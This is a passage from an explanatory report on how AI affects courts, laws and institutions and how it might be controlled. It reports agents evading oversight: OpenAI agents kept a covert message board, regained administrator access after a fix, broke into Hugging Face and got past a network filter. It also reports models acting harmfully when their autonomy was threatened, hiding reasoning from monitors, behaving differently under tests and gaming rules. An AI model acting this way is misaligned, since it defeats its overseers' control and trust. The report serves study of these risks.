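The incidents also show how a repair can fail. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the route its agents had been using and replaced the package store with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. Two days later the agents had another message board and another way out. The research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so it may have kept the habit even though the messages were gone. On 19 July agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left in the store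 and used it to regain administrator access without repeating their work.

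## Records and legal analysis: how courts, agencies and laws respond

AI has already reached courts and legislatures, though in less dramatic ways than the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which changed no law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents may take on in a legal system: subjects of law, which do things that rules apply to; consumers of law, which use contracts and courts to pursue their goals; and producers or enforcers of law, which write rules, interpret them or penalise people who break them. The paper is mainly about future systems that outperform humans, but parts of these roles already exist.

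### Three roles in the legal system

Kolt uses "subject of law" in a practical sense. An agent isn't a legal person, but it can do things that would be unlawful if a human did them. The break-in of July 2026, which Hugging Face reported to law enforcement, is a real example. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that refer to models doing things that would be crimes, such as theft or extortion, if a human did them.

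The role of consumer is still mostly hypothetical. Kolt imagines an agent that buys market data under a contract and sues the seller for failing to deliver. The agent would lack standing, which is the right to bring a case, but it might hire a person to sue on its behalf. Kolt names two websites where agents can already hire people.

Existing software helps people use the law for themselves. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Schneier (2021) gives the example of DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets. According to a Guardian report he cites, DoNotPay had overturned 160,000 tickets in London and New York by June 2016.

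In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates indicated in 2025 that it planned to use AI to draft national laws, and in January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation had a similar plan for regulations. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. A few admitted this in October 2025, after people noticed made-up material in their rulings.

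AI agents that decide for themselves which laws to enforce, and against whom, remain hypothetical. Australia's Robodebt scheme enforced welfare law automatically, but officials had chosen the formula it used.

Kolt worries that agents that write the rules they have to follow could make those rules lenient. His real-world example is the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models, which credits several of those models with providing first-draft text. Kolt points out that Anthropic invited the models into this role and that they didn't scheme to get it. The Porto Alegre law likewise took effect because the city passed it, so both cases fit the rival explanation.

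### When good writing stops showing effort

AI can also affect an institution that hasn't adopted it, because people can use AI to write to the institution. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people send votes, comments, lawsuits and requests. In the processing stage, officials and judges weigh these and decide. In the feedback stage, the institution publishes its decisions and reasons, which people need to understand to challenge a decision or take part in the next one. AI can weaken the links between these stages even if every text it writes is harmless.

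Their main example is a public consultation that checks everyone's identity, so nobody can comment under a false name. Suppose a food agency proposes a new rule for bakeries. A well-argued four-page comment used to take a baker a whole weekend, so if 300 bakers sent one, officials could infer that the rule mattered a great deal to them. Now a chatbot can write one in two minutes, and the agency receives 6,000 comments.

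The agency has received more text, and each comment is admissible and comes from a real person, but officials can no longer tell bakers who fear closing from those who were mildly annoyed. If they read the comments as they used to, they will overestimate the opposition, but if they discount polished writing, they will ignore the bakers who did spend a weekend on their comments.

The extra text also takes time to read. At 15 minutes each, 300 comments take 75 hours and 6,000 take 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the effort of writing used to keep submissions within what staff could handle. Without that effort, each person has a reason to send more to be noticed, and the process gets slower for everyone.

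Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't solve this. Suppose a detector rejects 90 percent of 5,700 AI-written comments and 5 percent of the 300 that bakers wrote themselves. It would let 570 AI-written comments through and wrongly reject 15 of the others. But the 5,130 AI-written comments it rejected would also have come from real bakers, who were entitled to comment and may have meant what they submitted.

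An agency could instead use AI to sort the comments, but sorting errors would then determine who gets heard. Fees or complicated forms would reduce the number of comments, but mainly by excluding people with less time and money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest redesigning the channel, for example by asking people to vote on short statements or by consulting a randomly chosen panel of citizens. They admit that even these methods need a way to verify that participants are real people.

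The argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much AI-written text agencies receive. Overload is also older than language models. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to pull staff from running elections to answer them. In 2017, as Schneier recounts, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, perhaps half of them under stolen identities. Many of those fakes were crude. A sudden flood of submissions therefore doesn't show that AI is responsible unless there is also evidence of how they were written.

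### What the court records count

Court filings make this easier to check, because they cite earlier cases, and anyone with access to a law library can look up whether a case exists. Language models sometimes invent cases, an error known as hallucination. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions that deal with such inventions. It lists an early example from New York in June 2023, in which a brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

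The database grew from 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, to 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives yearly totals for the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by a software vendor, counts the database's American decisions that involved a lawyer.

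| Year | All American cases | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 526 | 207 |
| 2026 | 574 (January to June) | 361 (to October) |

Both monthly rates a little more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. About 60 percent of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, according to Legal Reader.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so these numbers don't measure the overall use of AI in court. They leave out filings in which nobody noticed a false citation and filings that people wrote with AI and checked properly. Some of the growth may come from better detection, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

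The totals also depend on who counts and how. In February 2026 a federal appeals court wrote that Charlotin had identified 239 American cases of lawyers submitting AI hallucinations. Vaquill (2026) counted 587 in October but warns that the two figures may be based on different definitions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined several tracking efforts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* and found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations.

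Even several thousand such filings a year would be a tiny fraction of what American courts receive. The records show that one kind of error is spreading quickly, but they don't include the total number of filings or the time judges spend on them, so they can't establish that courts are overloaded.

False citations may become less informative as models improve. When a filing contains one, the lawyer probably used AI carelessly. If future models stop inventing cases, Charlotin's total could fall while the number of AI-written motions rises, and judges need just as long to read a motion whose citations are all correct. The overload that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe would then be growing in filings that Charlotin's database doesn't cover.

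### Old rules and new costs

American judges have dealt with most of these cases under existing rules. Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases requires lawyers to make sure that their filings have a basis in law. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes how a New York judge applied it in a trademark dispute between toy companies. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Two filings made after the court demanded an explanation contained more false citations.

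In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a trial. The judge said she objected to the lawyer's refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI for legal research. Under Rule 11, he would have been at fault for citing cases he hadn't read even if he had found them without AI.

In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 for the fees and costs of the attorney who had reported him. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes another case, in which a lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they had spent on his invented citations. A chatbot can write a brief for almost nothing, so these awards support the claim that AI makes text much cheaper to produce than to verify. However, these were severe cases, and a typical false citation probably costs far less.

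Some courts have added rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". Judges had issued standing orders on AI, and bar authorities had published ethics opinions and offered training, but Pfefferkorn observes that the problem persisted.

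Weak and uneven penalties may be one reason. Legal Reader puts the recorded fines at more than $1.15 million, which averages about $1,000 for each of the 1,100 American cases from January 2025 to June 2026. Similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension. Another possible reason is that many people who represent themselves have never heard of the rules. A third is that specialised research tools, which look up real documents before answering, also make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and co-authors that put the tools' error rate at 17 to 33 percent.

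Automatic checking could help most with citations to cases that don't exist. These made up 53 percent of the 3,609 errors in an analysis that Legal Reader reports. Another 26 percent were misdescriptions of real cases, which a program that only looks up case names would miss.

It can be difficult to separate AI's contribution from other causes. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawsuit in which a judge restricted the plaintiff's right to file further motions in September 2025. One brief contained a chatbot's note introducing its revised version of the text, but the judge based the restriction on grounds other than the use of AI, including the lawsuit's improper purpose. The plaintiff's lawyer had also let other people use his login for the court's filing system to submit papers he hadn't read.

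The plaintiff then ignored the restriction and filed a series of motions, nearly all with signs of AI drafting, such as invented cases and leftover prompts. The court described a years-long pattern of abusive litigation. AI probably made the later motions easier to write, though it didn't start the abuse.

On any reasonable reading of their aims, the lawyers didn't intend the false citations, since a judge who discovered them would be less likely to rule in their favor. The chatbots had no information about the courtroom and couldn't file anything. They produced text in response to a prompt, much as a simple processor does. The text reached the judge because someone with access to the filing system submitted it, and a lawyer's signature gave it authority.

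### Exploits and patches

Schneier argued in 2021 that AI will find ways around rules while obeying them. False citations can't test this worry because they break the rules openly. He defines a hack as something a system's rules allow but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, which is close to what Liu and colleagues later called societal hacking. He compares tax law to a very large computer program. The American tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Tax lawyers and accountants already search them for flaws.

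Software makers can usually patch a flaw soon after researchers find it, but repairing a law can take years, partly because it may be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should do it. Schneier gives two examples from the 2017 US tax law. The law limited deductions for property tax, and when people tried to get around the limit by paying their 2018 bills in 2017, the tax authority issued a ruling before the year ended. A mistake in the same law left some families of dead soldiers with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed that it was a mistake, but The Hill reported in November 2019 that lawmakers were still under pressure to fix it.

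Schneier thinks this has been tolerable because finding a hack takes a person time, expertise and luck, and because people worry about their reputations. Software doesn't have these limits. If accountants find 20 new loopholes a year and the legislature closes 20, the number of open loopholes stays the same. If AI systems find 200 a year and the legislature still closes 20, the number grows by 180 a year. Schneier expects wealthy people and companies to benefit most, because they will control the systems that find the loopholes.

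He also expected a delay, because an AI system can only search rules that a computer can represent, and many laws are too ambiguous for that. He therefore thought the first AI-generated hacks would come in finance, where the rules are more precise. Ambiguity has offered less protection since 2021 because language models can work from the ordinary wording of a law, as they did in SocioHack. But it can still protect institutions, because a judge may decide that a scheme defeats the purpose of a statute and reject it without waiting for the legislature to change the wording.

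Schneier thinks defenders will win in the long run, since a legislator or a journalist could use the same technology to find the loopholes in a bill before it becomes law. The dangerous period is the transition, when AI can search all the old laws that nobody tested in this way. Even afterwards, AI would only help people find loopholes faster. Legislators would still have to agree to close them, and some loopholes exist because lobbyists asked for them.

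The historical record supports Schneier's claim that institutions patch slowly. Multinational companies used the "Double Irish with Dutch Sandwich" for about twenty years, although it was well known. The evidence for his other claim, that AI will find exploits much faster than people do, comes mainly from experiments. One example is the tax strategy that o1-preview apparently invented, but a new idea in an experiment is still far from being used in thousands of tax returns.

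### Gradual disempowerment

Schneier's hackers exploit institutions that still serve people, however imperfectly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether institutions that no longer needed people would still serve them. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that seeks power.

It starts from two reasons why economies, cultures and governments roughly serve human interests. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, though this is less visible. A government needs people to earn taxable incomes, serve in its army and staff its offices, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them fairly content. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order.

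If AI does more of this work, governments will depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would quickly empty its treasury. If that share falls to 20 percent and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, the government could ignore the strikers for much longer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

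Competition would push governments and companies towards this position even if nobody wanted it, because those that insisted on human workers would fall behind. Healthy institutions can restrain unhealthy ones, as when a government regulates an industry. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

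Some researchers expect AI to draft and interpret laws until the laws become too complicated for people to use without AI. Kolt worries that if AI agents detected every violation of a law, people might face penalties before they could challenge it in court. Today, officials discover only some violations, which leaves people room to resist an unjust law or campaign against it.

Each step of the argument is possible, but history supports some better than others. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, so voters don't automatically lose influence when a government finds another source of money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and strong institutions may have protected it. The important question is whether such institutions could survive if AI replaced many of the people in them, which oil has never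 done.

Existing records give the argument little direct support. People must still approve laws that AI drafts. In the Robodebt case, a government used automation against its own citizens for years, but it eventually ended the scheme and apologised. Some records even support the opposite view. DoNotPay helped drivers challenge the authorities, and most of the Americans in Charlotin's database were trying to use the courts without a lawyer. Their invented citations hurt them, but a more accurate model might give such people more influence over institutions than they have now.

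### The "normal technology" reply

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI down. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing an AI method, developing a product that uses it (innovation), a person or firm deciding to adopt the product, and the product spreading through society (diffusion). A review in Jotwell gives an example from legal work. Creating a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

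Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. Each stage has its own speed limits. Diffusion may also require changes in laws and social norms, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The delay gives institutions time to notice problems and respond. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that governments should invest in resilience by spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier.

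In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complex interactions with people and can't be predicted from the technology alone. They judge that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI hasn't happened, whereas few observers expected AI companions to become so common. They therefore accept that AI will cause unintended changes, and disagree with Schneier and Kulveit mainly about how fast those changes will come and whether people can keep control of them.

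The records on lawmaking tend to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law written by ChatGPT, but the later examples from the Emirates and the US Department of Transportation were still plans when Kolt described them. Courts also responded to false citations much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, by applying rules about honesty and diligence that were older than the technology.

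Court filings are much harder to reconcile with the idea that AI spreads slowly. Charlotin's database includes an April 2023 decision in which Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer whose filing contained a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public for less than five months. This happened without any court having to adopt AI or any law firm having to reorganise its work. A litigant with a chatbot at home can bypass most of the limits on how fast AI spreads, because courts have to accept filings from the public.

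Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can therefore still receive AI-written text almost immediately. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about this imbalance, and an institution's caution could make it worse, since clerks who read everything themselves will fall behind sooner. A court with a backlog would have a strong reason to let software sort its filings. If it did, fewer people would take part in its decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, although the immediate cause would be the backlog rather than a more intelligent machine.

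## What can be predicted and controlled

Anyone who knew the settings of the program that sold futures on 6 May 2010 could have predicted its next order, but not the size of the crash that followed. Robodebt's harm was easy to foresee, but the government took years to stop it. Predicting what a system will do next, predicting its effect on society, and correcting that effect once people see it are therefore separate problems, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

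### Why no program can check every program for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever. Turing and Church showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

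No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a second program that runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then opens a dam above a town. The second program harms people exactly when T finishes, so a perfect harm checker could be used to determine whether T finishes, and no procedure can do that for every T. It is also impossible to build a guard that blocks every harmful program and lets all the others run, because the guard would have to work out which programs are harmful.

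The proof has little to do with intelligence, since T may be only a few lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard tiny programs can be to analyze with "busy beavers", the Turing machines that write the most symbols for their size before they stop. The best machine known with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody could prove whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases in 2024. People can answer particular questions of this kind even though no procedure answers all of them.

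The theorem also concerns a checker that never approves a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A cautious organisation could instead use a checker that approves a program only when it has a proof of safety. This checker would block many harmless programs, but it would approve a harmful one only if the proof rested on a false assumption.

### What engineers can prove about restricted systems

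Engineers already prove properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but think such proofs won't help with a superintelligent machine, which would need powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They point out that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas an engineer can start with parts proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. If its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle test every one, but even a 40-character message takes 320 bits, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ inputs, far too many to test in practice.

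They therefore suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always finishes, but an agent may not finish, because it calls its model repeatedly and nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues would add a step counter that forces the agent to stop, and limit the system to about 32 final states so that specialists could examine each one. They acknowledge that guaranteeing a system will stop doesn't make it safe, but only makes it possible, in principle, to find out whether it is.

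A filter that blocked every claim without a receipt would have stopped the tax agent's kitchen-laptop deductions, but someone would have had to think of requiring receipts. A filter that only checked the arithmetic would have passed every $1,450 claim. Even a good filter that examines one return at a time can't detect that the tax office is about to lower its threshold because of all the other returns.

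### When safe systems form an unsafe group

Großmann argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that we can't infer the safety of a group of AI systems from the safety of its members. A guarantee for a single system therefore doesn't remove the need to test the group. Similarly, we can't infer from tests of the group alone that it will be safe when it deals with people and institutions.

Suppose a court can read 1,000 filings a day, and 500 agents each submit three honest ones a day. Every agent passes a test that allows up to five filings a day, but the court falls another 500 filings behind each day. No agent has done anything wrong, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the backlog.

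Großmann also cites experiments. In one, by De Marzo and co-authors, agents conformed to one another until the population moved towards the opposite of their default opinion. In another, by Bajaj and co-authors, changing the order in which agents interacted altered the group's decision, even though the models and prompts stayed the same. He concedes that no such study established that each agent was perfectly aligned at the start, so the experiments are better evidence about today's safety training than about ideal agents.

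*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to extend the guarantee to the whole group of agents. The approach has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or calculates a limit on the chance that it won't. For the court, the world model would include the number of other agents and how many filings the staff can read. The specification might require a 99.9 percent chance that the backlog stays below one week. The verifier would reject the 500 agents before anyone released them.

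Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's help, they suggest, it probably fails less than once per million miles. This estimate is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without failing. They add that the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The cars would then have made driving conditions different from those in the test.

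Backup systems can reduce risk. If two checkers each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Two checkers that run on the same language model are unlikely to be independent, since they may miss the same kinds of actions.

The approach answers Großmann's logical point, because a world model can describe a group of systems as well as a single one. He replies that the guarantee still depends on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing society is a lot to assume. For the court, someone would have to predict how many agents other companies will release and how many more people will sue once filing is cheap. A railway company knows far more about its tracks than anyone does about these numbers, so the method suits railways much better than courts.

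### Fewer channels, and answers nobody acts on

Removing a channel can prevent an effect even if nobody can predict what the system would have done with it. The tax agent can't learn the office's threshold if it never sees the replies, and it can't submit a thousand returns overnight if an accountant has to file each one. But without the replies, the agent also can't learn from honest mistakes.

The evidence for this measure is good when people know the channels. Knight's router could do no more damage once staff had cut it off. But OpenAI's agents used a package store as a message board, so a list of intended channels may be incomplete. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which people isolate a machine completely and give up most of its benefits.

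Even if a question-answering system's only output is its answers, it can still change the world when people act on them. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggest occasionally, at random, keeping an answer sealed until the outcome is known, and scoring the system only on those sealed answers. The system then gains nothing from giving a self-fulfilling answer.

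A system scored only on sealed forecasts can produce forecasts that become wrong when published. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home when a forecast favours her. If she would get 60 percent when voters see no forecast, the system should say 60, but publishing that forecast would lower her vote and make it wrong. The system has no reason to steer the election, but it could find the forecast that would come true if published, 58 percent, only by considering how voters would react.

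A hospital can measure a risk score's accuracy by randomly withholding the response to the score from some patients. That may be unacceptable if the score warns of a deadly illness. This safeguard can also fail if a company runs several forecasters this way and keeps the one whose published forecasts come true most often, because selection can favour forecasters that influence outcomes, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

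### A price on side effects

Developers can also make an agent pay for changing things it didn't need to change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a comparison state called the baseline, and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Relative reachability, the preferred measure of d, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world.

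Suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. The robot can be on either side of the room, and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are four possible states. At first the robot can reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two in which the vase is whole, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. The robot earns 10 points for taking the direct route, which breaks the vase, and 9 for taking a detour that leaves it whole.

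| Weight β | Direct route | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9 | Breaks the vase |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | Takes the detour |

The penalty shouldn't stop a robot from breaking eggs when somebody has asked for an omelette. Suppose the omelette is worth 10 points and breaking the eggs gives d = 0.5. If β is 4, the penalty is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, so the robot gains 8 points by making the omelette. If β is 25, the penalty is 12.5 points and the robot would lose 2.5 points, so it does nothing.

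The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent may reverse the good it has done. For example, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back to be smashed because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted.

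Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and including the action's delayed effects. The method worked in small grid worlds with a simple learning program, but they don't claim it solves the whole problem. Großmann considers such penalties much harder to apply in open social environments. To calculate the penalty for an agent's effects on a tax office, the developer would have to know how the office would have behaved without the agent.

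The penalty can also miss effects that agents cause together. Suppose the office lowers its threshold after 100,000 borderline claims, and fifty agents file 3,000 each. If one agent had filed nothing, the office would still have received 147,000 claims and lowered the threshold. Each agent would therefore receive no penalty for the change, although together they caused it.

### Testing systems and draft laws before release

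Trials in simulated institutions let developers see harmful plans before anyone can carry them out. They cost less than a trial in a real tax office, and nobody loses money if a plan works. SocioHack shows that such trials can reveal when a model seeks loopholes in ways its refusals don't prevent. Developers therefore have good reason to delay a release after a poor result, but a good result is weaker evidence of safety because the real institution may react in ways the simulation leaves out.

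The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and co-authors in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Knowing about tests may have made the models look safer than they were.

Liu and colleagues propose that lawmakers use the same simulations to test a draft law for gaps before people exploit them. They also recommend that lawmakers design penalties and incentives on the assumption that people will act on advice from AI.

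Fratrič and colleagues think that a public body with enough computing power could test every new law in this way. Since lawyers disagree about what a provision means, the body could test several readings and publish the results. The main obstacle is still translating laws into formal rules.

Sadler and Sherburn instructed AI models to review legislation for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel and find serious flaws before it took effect. The early-2025 models they tested scored poorly, even though the researchers had shortened the laws.

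A program that reviews draft laws could be worth using even if it misses most flaws, because closing a gap may take one amendment before a law passes and years afterwards. The main drawback is false alarms. If the program reports 400 possible gaps and a lawyer needs two hours to check each, the review takes 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The program could also help people who want to exploit the gaps, so legislators benefit most if they run it first and act on what it finds.

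### Monitoring outcomes after release

Several defences inside the model, including heavier penalties and self-review, failed in SocioHack, so Liu and colleagues want developers to monitor outcomes as well as prompts. An agent can do harm by combining actions that are each permissible, and a filter that checks them one at a time may approve them all.

Großmann lists reasons why monitoring an agent's words and actions may fail. Monitors become less reliable when agents know about them, and training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning. Outcomes such as petrol prices or court delays are harder to disguise. For example, economists used the German price records to detect higher margins without knowing which stations had bought the software.

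Monitoring outcomes can be slow, though, since the German margins took about a year to rise. Measuring harm also doesn't correct it if the people who see the measurements count the harm as a gain, as happened with Robodebt. Monitoring works best if somebody records the aims and starting conditions before release, and if the people harmed can force a response.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on both feedback loops and monitoring. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the analysis must include the system's interaction with other AI systems, which is part of Großmann's concern about groups.

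These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

These rules would probably not cover some of the systems that caused trouble in the past. The Act's high-risk list doesn't include software that sets petrol prices. Decisions about public benefits are on the list, but the Act's introductory text excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not count as AI. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its parameters stay fixed and it adapts only through the results in its prompt, as Fish and colleagues' pricing agents did.

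### Pausing and withdrawing a system

A pause can work even before anyone understands what went wrong. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps, including a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

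On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

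These cases show that developers can stop valuable work when they choose to, but not that a pause fixes the cause, since the September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The benefit of a pause depends on what the developer changes during it. The developer also loses time while its competitors carry on, which gives it a reason to keep a voluntary pause short.

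A model is easiest to withdraw before its release, because no outsider depends on it yet. After release, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Switching a model off also doesn't reverse what has already happened. The tax office, for example, would keep its lower threshold until somebody raised it.

### Giving AI agents legal duties

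Another proposal is to build agents that refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly and require people to design agents that obey them. An agent would be a "legal actor" with duties but not necessarily rights, so it wouldn't become a legal person. The paper compares such an agent to a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. If such a knife existed, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The people who make and use agents would still be responsible for making sure the agents follow the law.

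They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that is useful. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police.

The law could punish people after a lawbreaking AI agent does damage, or require agents to pass a test before anyone uses them. O'Keefe and colleagues favour advance tests most strongly for AI agents used by governments, because legal immunities often protect governments from lawsuits. Courts could also cancel an agent's unlawful decisions. *Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent's official act could be void unless the agent had passed such a test.

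More intelligence could sometimes make a system easier to control. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, used a formula that could not refuse to calculate an unlawful debt. An agent that could read the Social Security Act might have refused, but this would have helped only if officials had chosen to use the agent and had been unable to replace it with a formula when it refused.

Experiments give reason to doubt that telling an agent to obey a rule is enough. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants for a company. Their instructions included an environmental rule that required certified suppliers for large purchases, but these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models did not always follow the rule, and stating a penalty could make violations more attractive. If a certified order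 costs $190,000, an uncertified one costs $100,000 and the fine is $20,000, breaking the rule saves $70,000, so an agent that treats the fine as a price will break it.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents and people broke copyright rules at similar rates under neutral instructions. When both were told to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

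*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the further objection that an agent might follow the law only while it expects someone to be watching. It cites stress tests of 16 advanced models in simulated companies. Every major model did something harmful in at least some cases when it faced a threat to its autonomy or a conflict with its operator's goals. Some acknowledged a rule in their written reasoning and then broke it.

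An agent that sincerely obeys the law can still follow its letter while defeating its purpose. The tax agent, for example, was already instructed to stay within the law. *Law-Following AI* lists this problem among its open questions, since an agent limited to legal means has a strong incentive to find gaps before lawmakers can close them. Kolt doubts that sanctions can solve the problem, and asks whether an agent could treat the law as a duty instead of an obstacle. He adds that the difference would be hard to measure, because agents also tend to game measurements.

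*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the method of interpretation as something designers must choose. A textualist agent follows the wording of a law, so it might claim a $1,450 deduction for a kitchen laptop because nothing defines "reasonable costs". A purposivist agent considers what the deduction is for, and would probably claim only what the client had spent on working from home. It would defeat the purpose of fewer laws, but it would also have to decide what a legislature meant, which people often dispute. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a "lower bound" that other safety measures should add to.

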